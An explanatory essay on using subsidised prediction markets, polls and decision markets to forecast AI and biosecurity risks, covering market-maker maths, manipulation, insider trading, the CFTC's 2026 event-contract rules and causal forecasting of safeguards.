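The United States eventually got large commercial exchanges. Trading on registered prediction markets passed $25 billion in 2025, according to the CFTC's proposed rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (June 2026). Much of the trading is on sport. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) reports that sports contracts alone reached about $6 billion in December 2025, across 1.55 million customer accounts.

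Some of these markets are useful to officials. The CFTC cites a Federal Reserve study which found that prices on Kalshi, a large American exchange, may reflect the range of plausible economic outcomes better than surveys do. But economic statistics come out every month, and plenty of people already want to bet on them. An exchange earns fees on trading, so it has little reason to list a question that hardly anyone wants to trade. A health ministry might badly want a market forecast of the share of test orders for dangerous DNA sequences that suppliers will fill next year, but that question would probably attract far fewer traders than the Super Bowl.

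### Subsidising the questions nobody bets on

In a market without a subsidy, one trader's gain is another's loss, and after fees traders as a group lose money. An expert on DNA screening can therefore profit only if someone less informed trades against her. Fans fill this role in football markets, but DNA screening has no similar following. An expert who expects to trade only against other experts has no financial reason to take part.

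A sponsor can solve this by putting up money for informed people to win. In 2026 the economists Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh argued for well-funded markets on the impacts of AI. The money has to come from a sponsor because published forecasts are a public good.

The sponsor doesn't have to find traders and hand out cash. It can fund an automated market maker, which is a program that always offers to buy or sell at some price. The economist Robin Hanson, another of the 2008 authors, devised the standard version, the logarithmic market scoring rule. The program counts the Yes contracts it has sold, y, and the No contracts, n. Each contract pays $1 if it turns out right. The program then calculates a cost function:

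C(y, n) = b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

A trader who buys contracts pays the increase in C. The current price of a Yes contract is

p = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

so the price rises as people buy Yes and falls as they buy No. The sponsor chooses b, which sets the size of the market. With a large b, it takes a lot of money to move the price.

Suppose the sponsor sets b at $100,000 and opens a market on whether a rival's freely downloadable AI model will match a leading company's on a named virology test by June. Initially y and n are both zero, so the price is 50 cents and C is $69,315. A trader who follows the technology closely believes the probability is 60 per cent. To move the price to 60 cents, she buys 40,547 Yes contracts. This raises C to $91,629, so she pays $22,314, or about 55 cents per contract.

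| Outcome | She receives | Her profit |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | $40,547 | $18,232 |
| No | $0 | −$22,314 |
| Average, if the true probability is 60% | $24,328 | $2,014 |

She expects to gain about $2,000 for correcting the price by ten percentage points. She does best by moving the price exactly to her own belief. If she stopped at 58 cents, she would miss some contracts that were still worth buying, and if she went on to 62 cents, she would pay more for the last ones than she thinks they are worth. The incentive is the same as with the Brier score, except that she is paid only for improving on the previous forecast. If she is wrong and the true probability is 50 per cent, she should expect to lose about $2,000.

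The sponsor's loss is limited, however many people trade. If the event happens when the price is p, the sponsor loses b × ln(p/0.5) in total, which is $58,779 at a final price of 90 per cent. The most the sponsor can lose is b × ln 2, or about $69,300, if traders push the price all the way to certainty and are right. A foundation can therefore set aside the full amount in advance.

This limit applies to a market that opens at 50 per cent. A sponsor that opens a market on a rare event at 1 per cent could lose as much as $460,500 if the event happens. But if 1 per cent was the right opening price, the sponsor's expected loss is at most $5,600, even if traders learn the outcome in advance.

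### Thin trading

Subsidies are the traditional answer to critics of prediction markets, who often object that a price based on a handful of trades means very little. Cheap AI forecasts have made that answer much more convincing. When a forecast took a skilled person several days, $2,000 was perhaps a reasonable reward for a ten-point correction. An AI system that charges $8 per forecast would be worth using for a much smaller reward. With the liquidity parameter b at $1,000, the same correction earns about $20, and the sponsor can lose at most $693. A thousand such markets would cost the sponsor less than $700,000 even if it lost the maximum on every one.

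If the traders all use the same few AI models, the price is just those models' forecast, which the government could have bought directly. A market is worth subsidizing when it attracts people who know something that isn't in the news. For example, a salesman at a DNA supplier might notice that customers are asking how to avoid screening, but nobody would think to invite him to join a panel of forecasters.

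Even with a large subsidy, traders earn very little by correcting the prices of rare events. Suppose the market price implies a 2 per cent chance of an engineered epidemic, and a trader rightly believes the chance is 1 per cent. With b at $100,000, she has to stake $69,315 on No to correct the price, and she expects to make $312. She would earn more by putting the money in a savings account at 4 per cent annual interest for six weeks. The forecasts that matter most for technology risk often depend on distinguishing between probabilities this low.

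### Why long contracts stay overpriced

The problem is worse for contracts that run longer. Exchanges normally require traders to put up the full amount they could lose, and hold this collateral until the contract pays out. If the collateral earns no interest, a trader who bets against a rare event gives up years of income from that money for a very small gain.

If an event has a 1 per cent chance of happening within ten years, a ten-year No contract, which pays $1 if the event doesn't happen, has an expected payout of 99 cents. But a trader who can earn 4 per cent a year elsewhere needs to invest only 67 cents today to have 99 cents in ten years, so she won't pay more than that for No. Since a Yes and a No contract together pay exactly $1, she won't bet against Yes once its price is below 33 cents.

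Buying Yes makes no sense at that price either, because a 1 per cent chance of a dollar in ten years is worth less than a cent today. At any price between about 1 cent and 33 cents, a trader who knows the true probability has no reason to trade, so the price will stay wherever the opening quote or an enthusiast's trade set it. The table shows how high the price can stay when the true probability is 1 per cent and traders can earn 4 per cent elsewhere.

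| Time until payout | Collateral earns nothing | Collateral earns 3% | Collateral earns 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.8% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 years | 18.6% | 5.7% | 1.0% |
| 10 years | 33.1% | 10.1% | 1.0% |

The headline "markets put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2036 at 15 per cent" might appear even if every informed trader believed the risk was 1 per cent.

The obvious remedy is to pay interest on collateral, as Kalshi began to do in 2024. The rate has to be close to what traders could earn elsewhere, since a shortfall of one percentage point still allows a tenfold error over ten years. A sponsor could make up the difference, but this would be expensive for a market with a lot of money in it. Listing a new one-year contract each year would be cheaper. These contracts provide a price for the coming year's risk, which is often what an official needs, but not a direct estimate for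 2036.

### Payouts after a catastrophe

Nobody would be alive to collect winnings from a bet on human extinction. A Yes contract is therefore worthless whether the probability is one in a million or one in two. Its price should fall to zero if collateral earns full interest, and would give a government no information about the risk.

Lesser disasters cause a milder version of the same error. Suppose traders believe a catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and that half the time it would bring down the exchange or the banking system. Then Yes pays in 5 per cent of cases and No pays in 90 per cent. The two contracts are equally good value when Yes costs 5.3 cents, so the price would imply about half the risk that traders believe exists. This error pushes the price down while idle collateral holds it up, and there's no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

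Sponsors can ask about earlier events after which traders could still collect their winnings, such as a day-long blackout or the theft of a dangerous AI model. Karger and colleagues proposed such indicator questions for forecasters, but neither markets nor tournaments test how these events are linked to the larger catastrophe. Prediction polls are a better way to ask about extinction itself, because reciprocal scoring lets sponsors pay participants without waiting for the outcome.

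### Manipulation

A company might pay to make its product look safe. Suppose a market with b at $100,000 correctly puts the chance of an AI accident at 10 per cent, and the developer pushes the price down to 2 per cent. The developer has to stake about $161,000 and should expect to lose about $8,400 of it, which is very little for a company about to launch a product worth billions.

Defenders of markets reply that anyone who knows the true probability is 10 per cent can expect to win the $8,400 by pushing the price back up, and then the company has to pay again. A 2006 laboratory experiment by Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter supported this argument. They promised some traders a bonus for driving the price up, but the other traders allowed for it, and prices were no less accurate than in markets without manipulators.

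Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi tested whether prediction markets can be manipulated by placing random trades in 817 markets on Manifold, a site that uses play money. The effect on prices had faded somewhat after 60 days but was still detectable. Markets with more traders, or with an outside source of forecasts on the same question, were harder to move. The experiment probably overstates the risk of manipulation in markets with real money, where traders have more to gain by correcting a wrong price. But a market on DNA screening would be more like the small Manifold markets than a market on a presidential election, and so easier to manipulate.

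This creates a trade-off for sponsors. With machine traders, a b of $1,000 may be enough to get an accurate price, but it also cuts the developer's expected cost of hiding a 10 per cent risk from $8,400 to $84. A sponsor should probably base the size of its subsidy more on how much somebody would pay to mislead readers than on what it takes to attract forecasters. Officials can also guard against manipulation at no cost by using the average price over several weeks and comparing it with forecasts from a poll.

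### Insider trading

Staff at an AI company may know the results of a dangerous-capability test weeks before the public does. Suppose there is a market on whether the company will announce by December that a model has reached CB-2, the level at which it could stand in for rare weapons experts. An employee who has seen the results buys Yes until the price reaches 95 cents. A health ministry that follows the market then learns, before any announcement, that the model has probably reached CB-2. Some economists consider insider trading a benefit of prediction markets because it moves private information into a public price.

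But other traders will leave if they expect to lose to insiders. The subsidy reduces this problem because the sponsor absorbs the losses up to its limit. The effect on the company is more worrying. An employee who can profit from surprising news has a reason to keep it secret until he has finished buying, and perhaps to argue for delaying the announcement. A foreign intelligence service could also watch the price for signs of what the company's best model can do.

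Federal law already prohibits much insider trading on prediction markets. The CFTC's Rule 180.1 bars people from trading on confidential information they have misappropriated in breach of a duty to its source. In April 2026 the agency charged a member of the US armed forces who had allegedly used secret information about a military operation to trade contracts on Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader, on an unregistered platform. An AI company employee who traded on confidential test results would take the same kind of legal risk.

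The company itself can't breach its own confidence by trading. But the law generally defines the events people can trade on in this way as those beyond the control of the parties to the contract. A company that bet on its own release date would have trouble meeting that condition.

If the government wants to learn companies' test results, paying insiders to reveal them through a market is a roundabout way to do it. A law requiring companies to publish the results would give everyone the same information at the same time. Markets are more useful for things that no single company knows, such as how soon its rivals will catch up.

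### The Policy Analysis Market and the fear of paying for harm

The most notorious public prediction market, the Policy Analysis Market, never opened. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was about to launch it in 2003. Traders would have bought and sold contracts on political stability, economic conditions and military activity in eight Middle Eastern countries. Hanson helped to design it. The project's website also showed a few other possible contracts, including ones on the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a missile attack by North Korea.

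On 28 July two senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, denounced the project for letting people bet on terrorism. The Pentagon cancelled it the next day, too soon for anyone to have weighed the evidence. John Poindexter, who ran the office responsible, resigned within weeks. Hanson later studied the press coverage and found that better-informed articles tended to be more favourable, though he is not a neutral judge.

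A government has to answer for every question on a market it runs, in a way it doesn't for questions on a private exchange. The intelligence agencies' later markets were less exposed to criticism because the classified one was hidden from the public and SciCast was limited to science and technology.

The senators' fear had some basis. In 2017 a man bombed the team bus of the German football club Borussia Dortmund after buying options that would pay if the club's shares fell. A subsidised prediction market would add another way to profit from an attack, although defenders can fairly point out that the bomber used an ordinary stock market and that a terrorist with money could already bet against airlines or power companies. The profit could be large. Suppose a sponsor with b at $100,000 opens a contract on a day-long blackout at 1 per cent. A saboteur who buys Yes until the price reaches 50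 per cent pays $68,300. If he then causes the blackout, he collects $459,500, for a profit of $391,200 that comes entirely from the sponsor.

The limit of $2,000 per person suggested in 2008 would still let the saboteur make more than $108,000, because $2,000 buys about 110,000 contracts at prices this low. A limit on how much anyone can win would work better. A smaller subsidy would also work, since with b at $1,000 his profit from pushing the price to 50 per cent falls to about $3,900. The safest course is to choose events that no small group can bring about. For example, a market on whether the world's AI companies will double their spending on security is safer than one on whether a substation will be attacked, which one person could do.

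### US law in December 2026

The three proposals would now be subject to federal law that is largely new. Under the Commodity Exchange Act, an exchange that offers event contracts (the legal term for prediction-market contracts) to the general public must register with the CFTC. A registered exchange can then certify that a new contract complies with the law and list it the next business day.

In 2010, Congress added an exception known as the special rule. It allows the CFTC to block a contract that involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or activity unlawful under any federal or state law, if the agency finds the contract contrary to the public interest. The CFTC can add similar activities by regulation.

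For years the agency read this broadly, treating bets on elections as gaming. It blocked election contracts on those grounds in 2012 and again in 2023, when Kalshi wanted to list contracts on which party would control Congress. A federal court overturned the second decision in September 2024. The CFTC dropped its appeal in 2025 and, in February 2026, withdrew a stricter proposal from the previous administration. In June it proposed a narrower reading.

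The CFTC approved a final rule on 4 December. The rule amends the existing regulation and adds an appendix on event contracts involving the listed activities, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). Gayed reports that it takes effect 60 days after official publication and keeps the most important part of the June proposal, which is that a contract "involves" a listed activity only if something that happens in that activity determines its payout.

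In June, the CFTC gave examples of contracts that do and do not involve terrorism or war. A contract on whether a terrorist group will carry out a certain attack involves terrorism, but one on whether airports will tighten security screening does not, because a government decision settles it. A contract on the volume of oil passing through the Strait of Hormuz doesn't involve war, even though a war could stop the oil.

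Even if a contract involves a listed activity, the CFTC still has to show that the contract is contrary to the public interest. Under the June proposal, the agency would consider whether the price could inform economic decisions, whether the terms are clear enough to settle, how easily somebody could manipulate the market or exploit secrets, and whether the exchange can police it. A contract would not have to help people insure against losses, because providing useful information would also count in its favour. This is close to what the 2008 paper proposed, but without the small stakes.

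The review takes up to 90 days, a limit that EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) confirms for the final rule. In the June version, the CFTC had to begin the review within ten days of a contract's listing, and the contract could stay on the market if the agency had issued no order by the end of the review. The CFTC could ask the exchange to suspend trading during the review but could not require it under the special rule. A contract that expires within two months could therefore trade until it expired before the agency decided to prohibit it.

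A separate CFTC rule from November will require exchanges to report event contracts under the same system as futures, and to collect information on traders' identities, starting on 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). This will make it easier for investigators to see whether someone betting on a laboratory's announcement works there. The rule won't help with trading on offshore platforms, where the alleged Maduro trades took place.

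### The dispute with the states

State governments may still undo some of this. Several have tried to apply their gambling laws to event contracts, mainly because sports contracts look like sports bets and the exchanges don't hold state licences. The CFTC maintains that Congress gave it exclusive jurisdiction over trading on registered exchanges to prevent each state from setting its own rules. It cites a 2026 federal appeals court decision that described the agency's authority over event contracts as exclusive.

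The agency has been fighting for this position all year, and the lawsuits over sports contracts continue. In January its new chairman, Michael Selig, said it would join them, as O'Boyle (2026) reported in *Chair Selig Says CFTC Will Get Involved In Prediction Market Lawsuits*. In October it published two more rules. One removed licensed sportsbooks from the legal definition of a swap, the type of derivative that many event contracts fall under, and the other proposed adding event contracts to that definition, according to Tupikova (2026) in *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*. Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* describes the aim as preventing states from regulating contracts on sport, politics and culture.

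This dispute could harm AI contracts even though it is not about them. New Hampshire, for example, defines gambling broadly enough to include risking money on almost any future event outside the bettor's control. If the states won a general ruling, a contract on a virology test could face as much legal risk there as one on a football match. A foundation thinking of subsidising a five-year market has to consider whether the market will stay legal for that long.

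### Which AI contracts could trade

The table gives predictions, based on the CFTC's June reasoning, of how the agency would treat some questions that a government worried about AI might ask. An exchange that wanted certainty could ask the CFTC for approval before listing a contract, instead of certifying the contract itself.

| Contract | Does it involve a listed activity? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
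| An AI model reaches a stated score on a published virology test by 30 June | No | Can trade |
| Congress requires DNA suppliers to screen orders by the end of 2028 | No | Can trade |
| A named company announces by December that a model has reached CB-2 | No | Can trade, if the exchange can keep insiders out |
| A US court convicts someone by 2030 of using AI to make a biological weapon | Probably not, since a court decision settles it | Can probably trade |
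| Reported US losses from AI-assisted fraud pass a stated sum in 2028 | Yes, unlawful activity | Can probably trade, as a general measure of crime |
| A politically motivated cyberattack cuts off New York's electricity for over a day | Yes, terrorism | Almost certainly blocked |
| A human-caused epidemic kills more than 100,000 people in 2028 | Yes, unless the terms exclude deliberate attacks | Probably blocked |

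The questions that can trade are mostly about what AI systems can do and how companies and governments respond, while those that can't are about the disasters themselves. Of the two indicators for an AI catastrophe discussed earlier, the blackout question was much more informative, but only the law exam question could trade freely. The blackout contract is nearly identical to one of the CFTC's examples of terrorism, and the agency considers contracts on terrorism, assassination and war "highly likely" to be against the public interest.

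The CFTC's reasons repeat the objections to the Policy Analysis Market in more careful language. People planning an attack could buy No to make it look unlikely. Officials with security clearances would be tempted to sell what they know, and somebody might carry out an attack to collect the payout. The CFTC also thinks such prices would contain very little information, because the people who know most are forbidden to trade. This last argument is the weakest, since outsiders in the ACE tournament forecast wars and coups quite well from public news. But the other three would justify caution about a contract that pays for a successful attack on a power grid.

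The epidemic contract raises a different problem, because a human-caused epidemic could begin with a laboratory accident or a deliberate release. Under the June proposal, a contract involves terrorism if terrorism could cause the event, unless its terms exclude that cause. An exchange could list a contract on accidents alone. That would interest a regulator of virus research, but it would be useless for deciding whether an AI model's biology filters are good enough. Traders might also wait years to be paid, since scientists and governments can dispute an epidemic's origin for that long, as they have with Covid-19.

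It isn't clear how far this principle extends. In the CFTC's examples, a contract on whether Iran's uranium enrichment plants still work involves war, because bombing could stop them from working. A contract on whether oil passes through the Strait of Hormuz doesn't, although war could stop that too. The difference seems to be that a measurement of commercial shipping settles the oil contract. If so, an exchange might be able to replace the epidemic question with one on total deaths from respiratory disease in official statistics, or on sales of protective masks. Either would avoid most of the legal risk and be much easier to settle, but neither would distinguish an engineered virus from a bad winter of ordinary respiratory disease.

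A prediction poll can use the original question without these workarounds. Participants stake nothing, so the CFTC has no event contract to block and a saboteur has no payout to collect.

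## Forecasting what a policy would change

Reformers propose that officials get a forecast for each policy option before they choose. For example, a health ministry deciding whether to make DNA suppliers screen their customers would need to know the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic both with compulsory screening and without it. It couldn't decide from a single estimate, such as a poll result of 1 per cent.

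In what Spokojny calls the policy evaluation model, officials propose, say, three interventions, and a panel of forecasters estimates how likely each one is to succeed and what will happen if the government does nothing new. Officials would have to define success in a way that somebody could check, which Spokojny considers a major improvement in itself. Spokojny concedes that nobody has rigorously studied how well such forecasts work.

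Hanson proposed using markets for the same purpose in 1999. In a decision market, people bet on an outcome under each policy, and the exchange cancels the bets on any policy the government doesn't adopt. Hanson's 2002 talk *Conditional Markets* gives another way to get the same estimate. One contract pays $1 if the United States moves its troops, and another pays $1 if it moves them and war follows. If these cost, say, 30 cents and 6 cents, traders put the chance of war after a troop move at 6/30, or 20 per cent.

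Hanson later imagined a system of government on this basis and named it futarchy. Voters would choose the country's goals, and speculators would identify the policies most likely to achieve them, according to the abstract reproduced in *Questions about Futarchy* (2005), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Elected representatives would oversee the measurement of national welfare so that traders could bet on it.

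### Why a useful rule can look dangerous

Panels and markets can both give a correct forecast that leads officials to the wrong decision. Suppose a government is considering a licensing rule for AI models, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the newest models are dangerous. Officials have private briefings, so they are 90 per cent likely to adopt the rule if the models are dangerous and 10 per cent likely if they aren't. The rule reduces the chance of a serious incident in both cases, from 50 to 30 per cent if the models are dangerous and from 4 to 2 per cent if they aren't.

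The forecasters know all these numbers but haven't seen the briefings. The table imagines the same situation arising 10,000 times.

| Situation | Cases | Incidents | Chance of an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger, rule | 1,800 | 540 | 30% |
| Danger, no rule | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| No danger, rule | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| No danger, no rule | 7,200 | 288 | 4% |
| All cases with the rule | 2,600 | 556 | 21.4% |
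| All cases without it | 7,400 | 388 | 5.2% |

The forecasters would correctly give about a 21 per cent chance of an incident if the government adopts the rule and 5 per cent if it doesn't. The gap exists because adoption is evidence that the danger is real. The chance that it is real rises from 20 per cent to 69 per cent if the government adopts the rule, and falls to under 3 per cent if it declines. A minister could easily misread the gap as showing that licensing quadruples the risk.

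To find the effect of the rule, forecasters have to compare the same level of danger with and without it, and then average the results using the original 20 per cent:

With the rule: 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.076

Without the rule: 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.132

So the rule cuts the risk from 13.2 per cent to 7.6 per cent. Statisticians write the misleading forecast as P(incident | rule), the chance of an incident once you learn that the government has adopted the rule. They write the useful one as P(incident | do(rule)), the chance if somebody imposed the rule whether or not the danger was real.

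In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight gives the example of a market on nuclear war, conditional on President Trump sending the US military to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would rightly consider the danger of American and Russian forces shooting at each other. But a no-fly zone would also suggest that the president was in an aggressive mood and might take other risks, and the market price would reflect those too.

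### Letting the market decide

Hanson argues in *Decision Selection Bias*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that the two kinds of probability differ only when a decision depends on information that the market prices don't include. He also thinks the difference rarely reverses the market's recommendation. The government could keep officials' secrets from influencing the decision by promising to follow that recommendation.

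Dynomight replies with a thought experiment about two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that has a 59 per cent chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. Each coin has its own market. When the markets close, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and cancels the other market.

Coin A is the slightly better choice, but traders should bid more for coin B if they expect to learn before the market closes whether it always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, buyers of coin B collect $1. If it always lands tails, its price collapses, the organiser flips coin A instead, and buyers of coin B get their money back. Buying coin B for less than $1 can therefore earn a profit with no risk of a loss.

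Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money site Manifold, tried this with real traders. Bailey revealed coin B's nature 24 hours before the market closed, and the price of coin B quickly rose to 90 per cent, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that this price was badly biased but argues that the bias appears only when new information arrives after the price is set and before the decision. By the time Bailey's market closed, everybody knew about coin B, and the prices were right. Officials who don't know when they will decide could run a market before each possible decision date, with "wait" as one of the options.

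This solves the problem in the coin example, but it would be hard for a government to do. A legislature may take months over a licensing rule, and news keeps arriving in that time. To avoid the bias, it would have to take the price just before the vote and then vote according to that price, without further debate. A company board deciding whether to keep its chief executive, one of Hanson's favourite examples, could do this more easily.

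Decision markets have rarely been used in practice. Manifold's users once let one choose their moves at rock, paper, scissors and beat a human opponent 4–3, but they would have had an even chance of winning by choosing at random.

### Sharing what officials know

A government that wants to keep the decision for itself can instead tell forecasters what it knows. If officials in the licensing example announce that the danger is real, forecasters will give a 30 per cent chance of an incident with the rule and 50 per cent without it, so the rule will not look harmful. Hanson has long made a similar recommendation for markets, that people with access to officials' information should be free to trade.

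The main problem is secrecy, because the briefings may contain information from spies or AI companies' confidential test results. Letting officials trade would keep the briefings secret but give the officials a financial stake in their own decisions. It would be better to give the briefings to a panel of forecasters with security clearances, like the one Perry World House proposed for the intelligence agencies.

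Forecasters need to know everything that affects both the decision and the risk, but even those with security clearance might miss something, because some of it may never appear in a briefing. For instance, a minister who is keen on licensing may also enforce other safety laws more strictly, which would make licensing look more effective than it is.

### Choosing at random

Forecasters don't need to see the briefings if the government sometimes decides at random instead of relying on them. Hanson suggests that a government using decision markets should randomly reject about 5 per cent of the changes it would otherwise have accepted. This does less harm than randomly adopting changes that nobody wanted.

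In the licensing example, officials want the rule in 2,600 of the 10,000 cases, and a dice roll would block it in 130 of those 2,600. The chance of an incident is 36 per cent when the rule is blocked and 21 per cent when it goes ahead, so the comparison now shows the rule's benefit.

A reader asked Hanson whether the market would have to cover only the random rejections. In this example it would, because if forecasters mix the 130 blocked cases with all the others that had no rule, the chance of an incident without the rule rises only from 5.2 to 5.8 per cent, and licensing still looks very bad.

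Hardly anyone would want to trade in a market on random rejections, because the exchange would cancel the bets unless officials wanted the rule and a random draw blocked it, which happens 1.3 per cent of the time. A trader who could expect to make $2,000 by correcting a price in an ordinary market would expect to make about $26 in this one.

A second reason for randomness is to encourage honest forecasts. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever the market rates more likely to make a profit. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind 2/5. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3.

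If she only corrects the solar forecast, the company chooses wind and cancels the bets on solar, so she earns nothing. She does better by also falsely claiming that wind has no chance. The company then chooses solar, the worse investment, and she is rewarded for improving the solar forecast. Similarly, a consultant who knew that an AI safeguard was weaker than everyone thought could profit by getting the regulator to adopt it.

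Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can make honesty every expert's single best strategy only if each option always has some chance of being chosen. Suppose two experts disagree only about an option that will never be chosen. Any given forecast would earn both of them the same expected score, so the payments can't make honesty the single best strategy for both. Dynomight proves a similar result for markets that cancel bets, and concludes that no payout formula can fix them.

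If the choice of policy is partly random, the sponsor can restore honest incentives by dividing each score by the probability that the chosen option had of being selected. An option with a 5 per cent chance then counts 20 times as much if it is chosen. Since 0.05 × 20 = 1, an expert's expected score is the same as if the government tried every option. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question from each exam. Students will prepare for every question if the assistant might mark any of them and gives extra weight to the ones least likely to be marked.

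The decision-maker can make the probability as small as they like, as long as it isn't zero, but making it smaller is expensive. In the subsidised market described earlier, the sponsor could lose at most about $69,300. Multiplying the payouts on an unlikely option by 20 would raise that maximum to about $1.4 million and require traders to put up far more collateral.

The harm to people may be larger. Each time officials want the licensing rule, a 5 per cent chance of blocking it raises the chance of an incident by 0.7 percentage points. If the incident would kill a million people, that means more than 7,000 expected deaths for the sake of a better forecast. No minister could defend this after a disaster. Random choice is much better suited to small decisions that an agency makes often, such as which laboratories to inspect or which DNA suppliers to test with fake orders.

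### Asking for the effect directly

The easiest remedy is to ask experts the causal question in plain words, by telling them to imagine that the government adopts the licensing rule for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the models are. In the example, they should then answer 7.6 per cent with the rule and 13.2 per cent without it.

A panel of experts can forecast what a policy would change, even though no prediction market could settle the question. Nobody will observe what would have happened under the option the government rejected, so professional pride is the experts' only incentive to forecast that outcome honestly, and some of them will already favour one of the policies.

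Alternatively, the government could ask a single expert which option to choose and pay her according to the result. If she gets a bonus when there is no incident, she has an incentive to recommend the licensing rule if she thinks it works. Chen and colleagues show that this can be done for a broad range of goals without ever choosing an option at random. But the government would learn only that the expert prefers licensing. If licensing is costly, the government also needs to know how much the rule cuts the risk, which in this case is 5.6 percentage points.

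### Biological risk with and without safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI and biological weapons in 2025 asked directly about the effects of safeguards. The participants were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert gave a 0.3 per cent chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts then reconsidered this under 13 possible advances in AI and several sets of safeguards:

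| Assumption | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team on a virology troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% |

The last two rows are the useful ones for policy. Both assume the same level of danger, so comparing them avoids most of the problem in the licensing example. The safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI added.

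Forecasting Research Institute staff describe a policy package with two parts. One part requires the most advanced models to be proprietary and protects them against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safety rules. The other requires DNA suppliers in major economies to screen both customers and orders. A government that could afford only one part would need a separate forecast for each.

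The increase from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent is harder to interpret. Most participants expected AI to match top virologists only after 2030, so if it did so by early 2026, they would also learn that AI was advancing faster than they had thought. Some of the increase probably reflects other dangers that would come with faster progress, so stopping models from passing this one test would probably not bring the risk all the way back to 0.3 per cent.

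### The economists' survey

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) studied longer-run effects in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 prominent economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 forecasters with very accurate records and 401 ordinary Americans, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5 per cent a year, slightly more than official forecasts.

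The survey also covered a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In that case, experts expected annual growth of around 4 per cent, with labour force participation, the share of adults who work or are looking for work, falling from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) reports that the economists, taken separately, expected 3.5 per cent growth and thought the richest tenth of Americans would hold 80 per cent of the wealth.

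Respondents to the survey also estimated that AI would cause about half of the fall in participation, or around 10 million jobs. This was a sensible question to include because an ageing population will reduce participation anyway, and a politician who saw only the 55 per cent figure might have blamed AI for the whole fall.

Experts strongly favoured retraining workers, while the public supported retraining, a job guarantee and a universal basic income. The economists expected retraining in the rapid scenario to raise participation by only about one percentage point, or 2.8 million people, equal to a little over a quarter of the jobs they expected AI to eliminate. Someone who accepts that forecast could still prefer a basic income, because the forecast doesn't determine how much to give people who don't find work.

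Only 5.2 per cent of the variation in the economists' forecasts came from differences between the scenarios for AI progress. Even if they all knew how capable AI would be in 2030, they would still disagree almost as much about its economic effects. Governments that want better economic forecasts might therefore learn more from studying how firms use AI than from another forecast of AI progress.

A formal model can produce a very different figure from the median opinion of 69 economists. In a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) modelled an extreme scenario in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and economic growth reaches 15 per cent a year. The economists considered a different scenario, so the two figures can't be compared directly. But a reader can change an assumption in a model and see how the result changes, which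 is difficult to do with a median opinion.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks for its next model. Within a day, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a forecasting model to estimate the effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the decision would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the delay.

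The effect is so small partly because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland expected a larger effect from a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to help build better ones. If a company observed a 14-day waiting period for every new model, this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A period of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that all these figures are very uncertain.

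The AI Futures Project wants a much longer pause, so it has a reason to point out how little this one achieves. The estimate also leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. Six weeks of security work might prevent the theft of a dangerous model, even if the delay hardly slowed AI progress. A separate forecast of the chance of theft, with and without the delay, would have been at least as useful as this estimate.

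Using a model did avoid the problem in the licensing example. A company may be more likely to delay training when it thinks dangerous capabilities are close. An ordinary conditional forecast could therefore have linked delays to an earlier arrival of dangerous capabilities, making a delay look harmful.

### Which of these forecasts can be scored

Most of these numbers will never get a Brier score, including the ones that matter most for policy.

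| Forecast | Can anyone score it? |
|---|---|
| 1.5% chance of an epidemic in 2028 if AI matches top virologists | Yes, after 2028 |
| 1.25% without safeguards and 0.4% with them | At most one of the two, and only if half of non-experts can make influenza virus |
| 55% participation by 2050 after rapid AI progress | Yes, in 2050, if the rapid scenario happens |
| AI causes half of the fall in participation | No, because nobody can observe the same economy without AI |
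| A six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days | No, because nobody can observe the same company without the delay |

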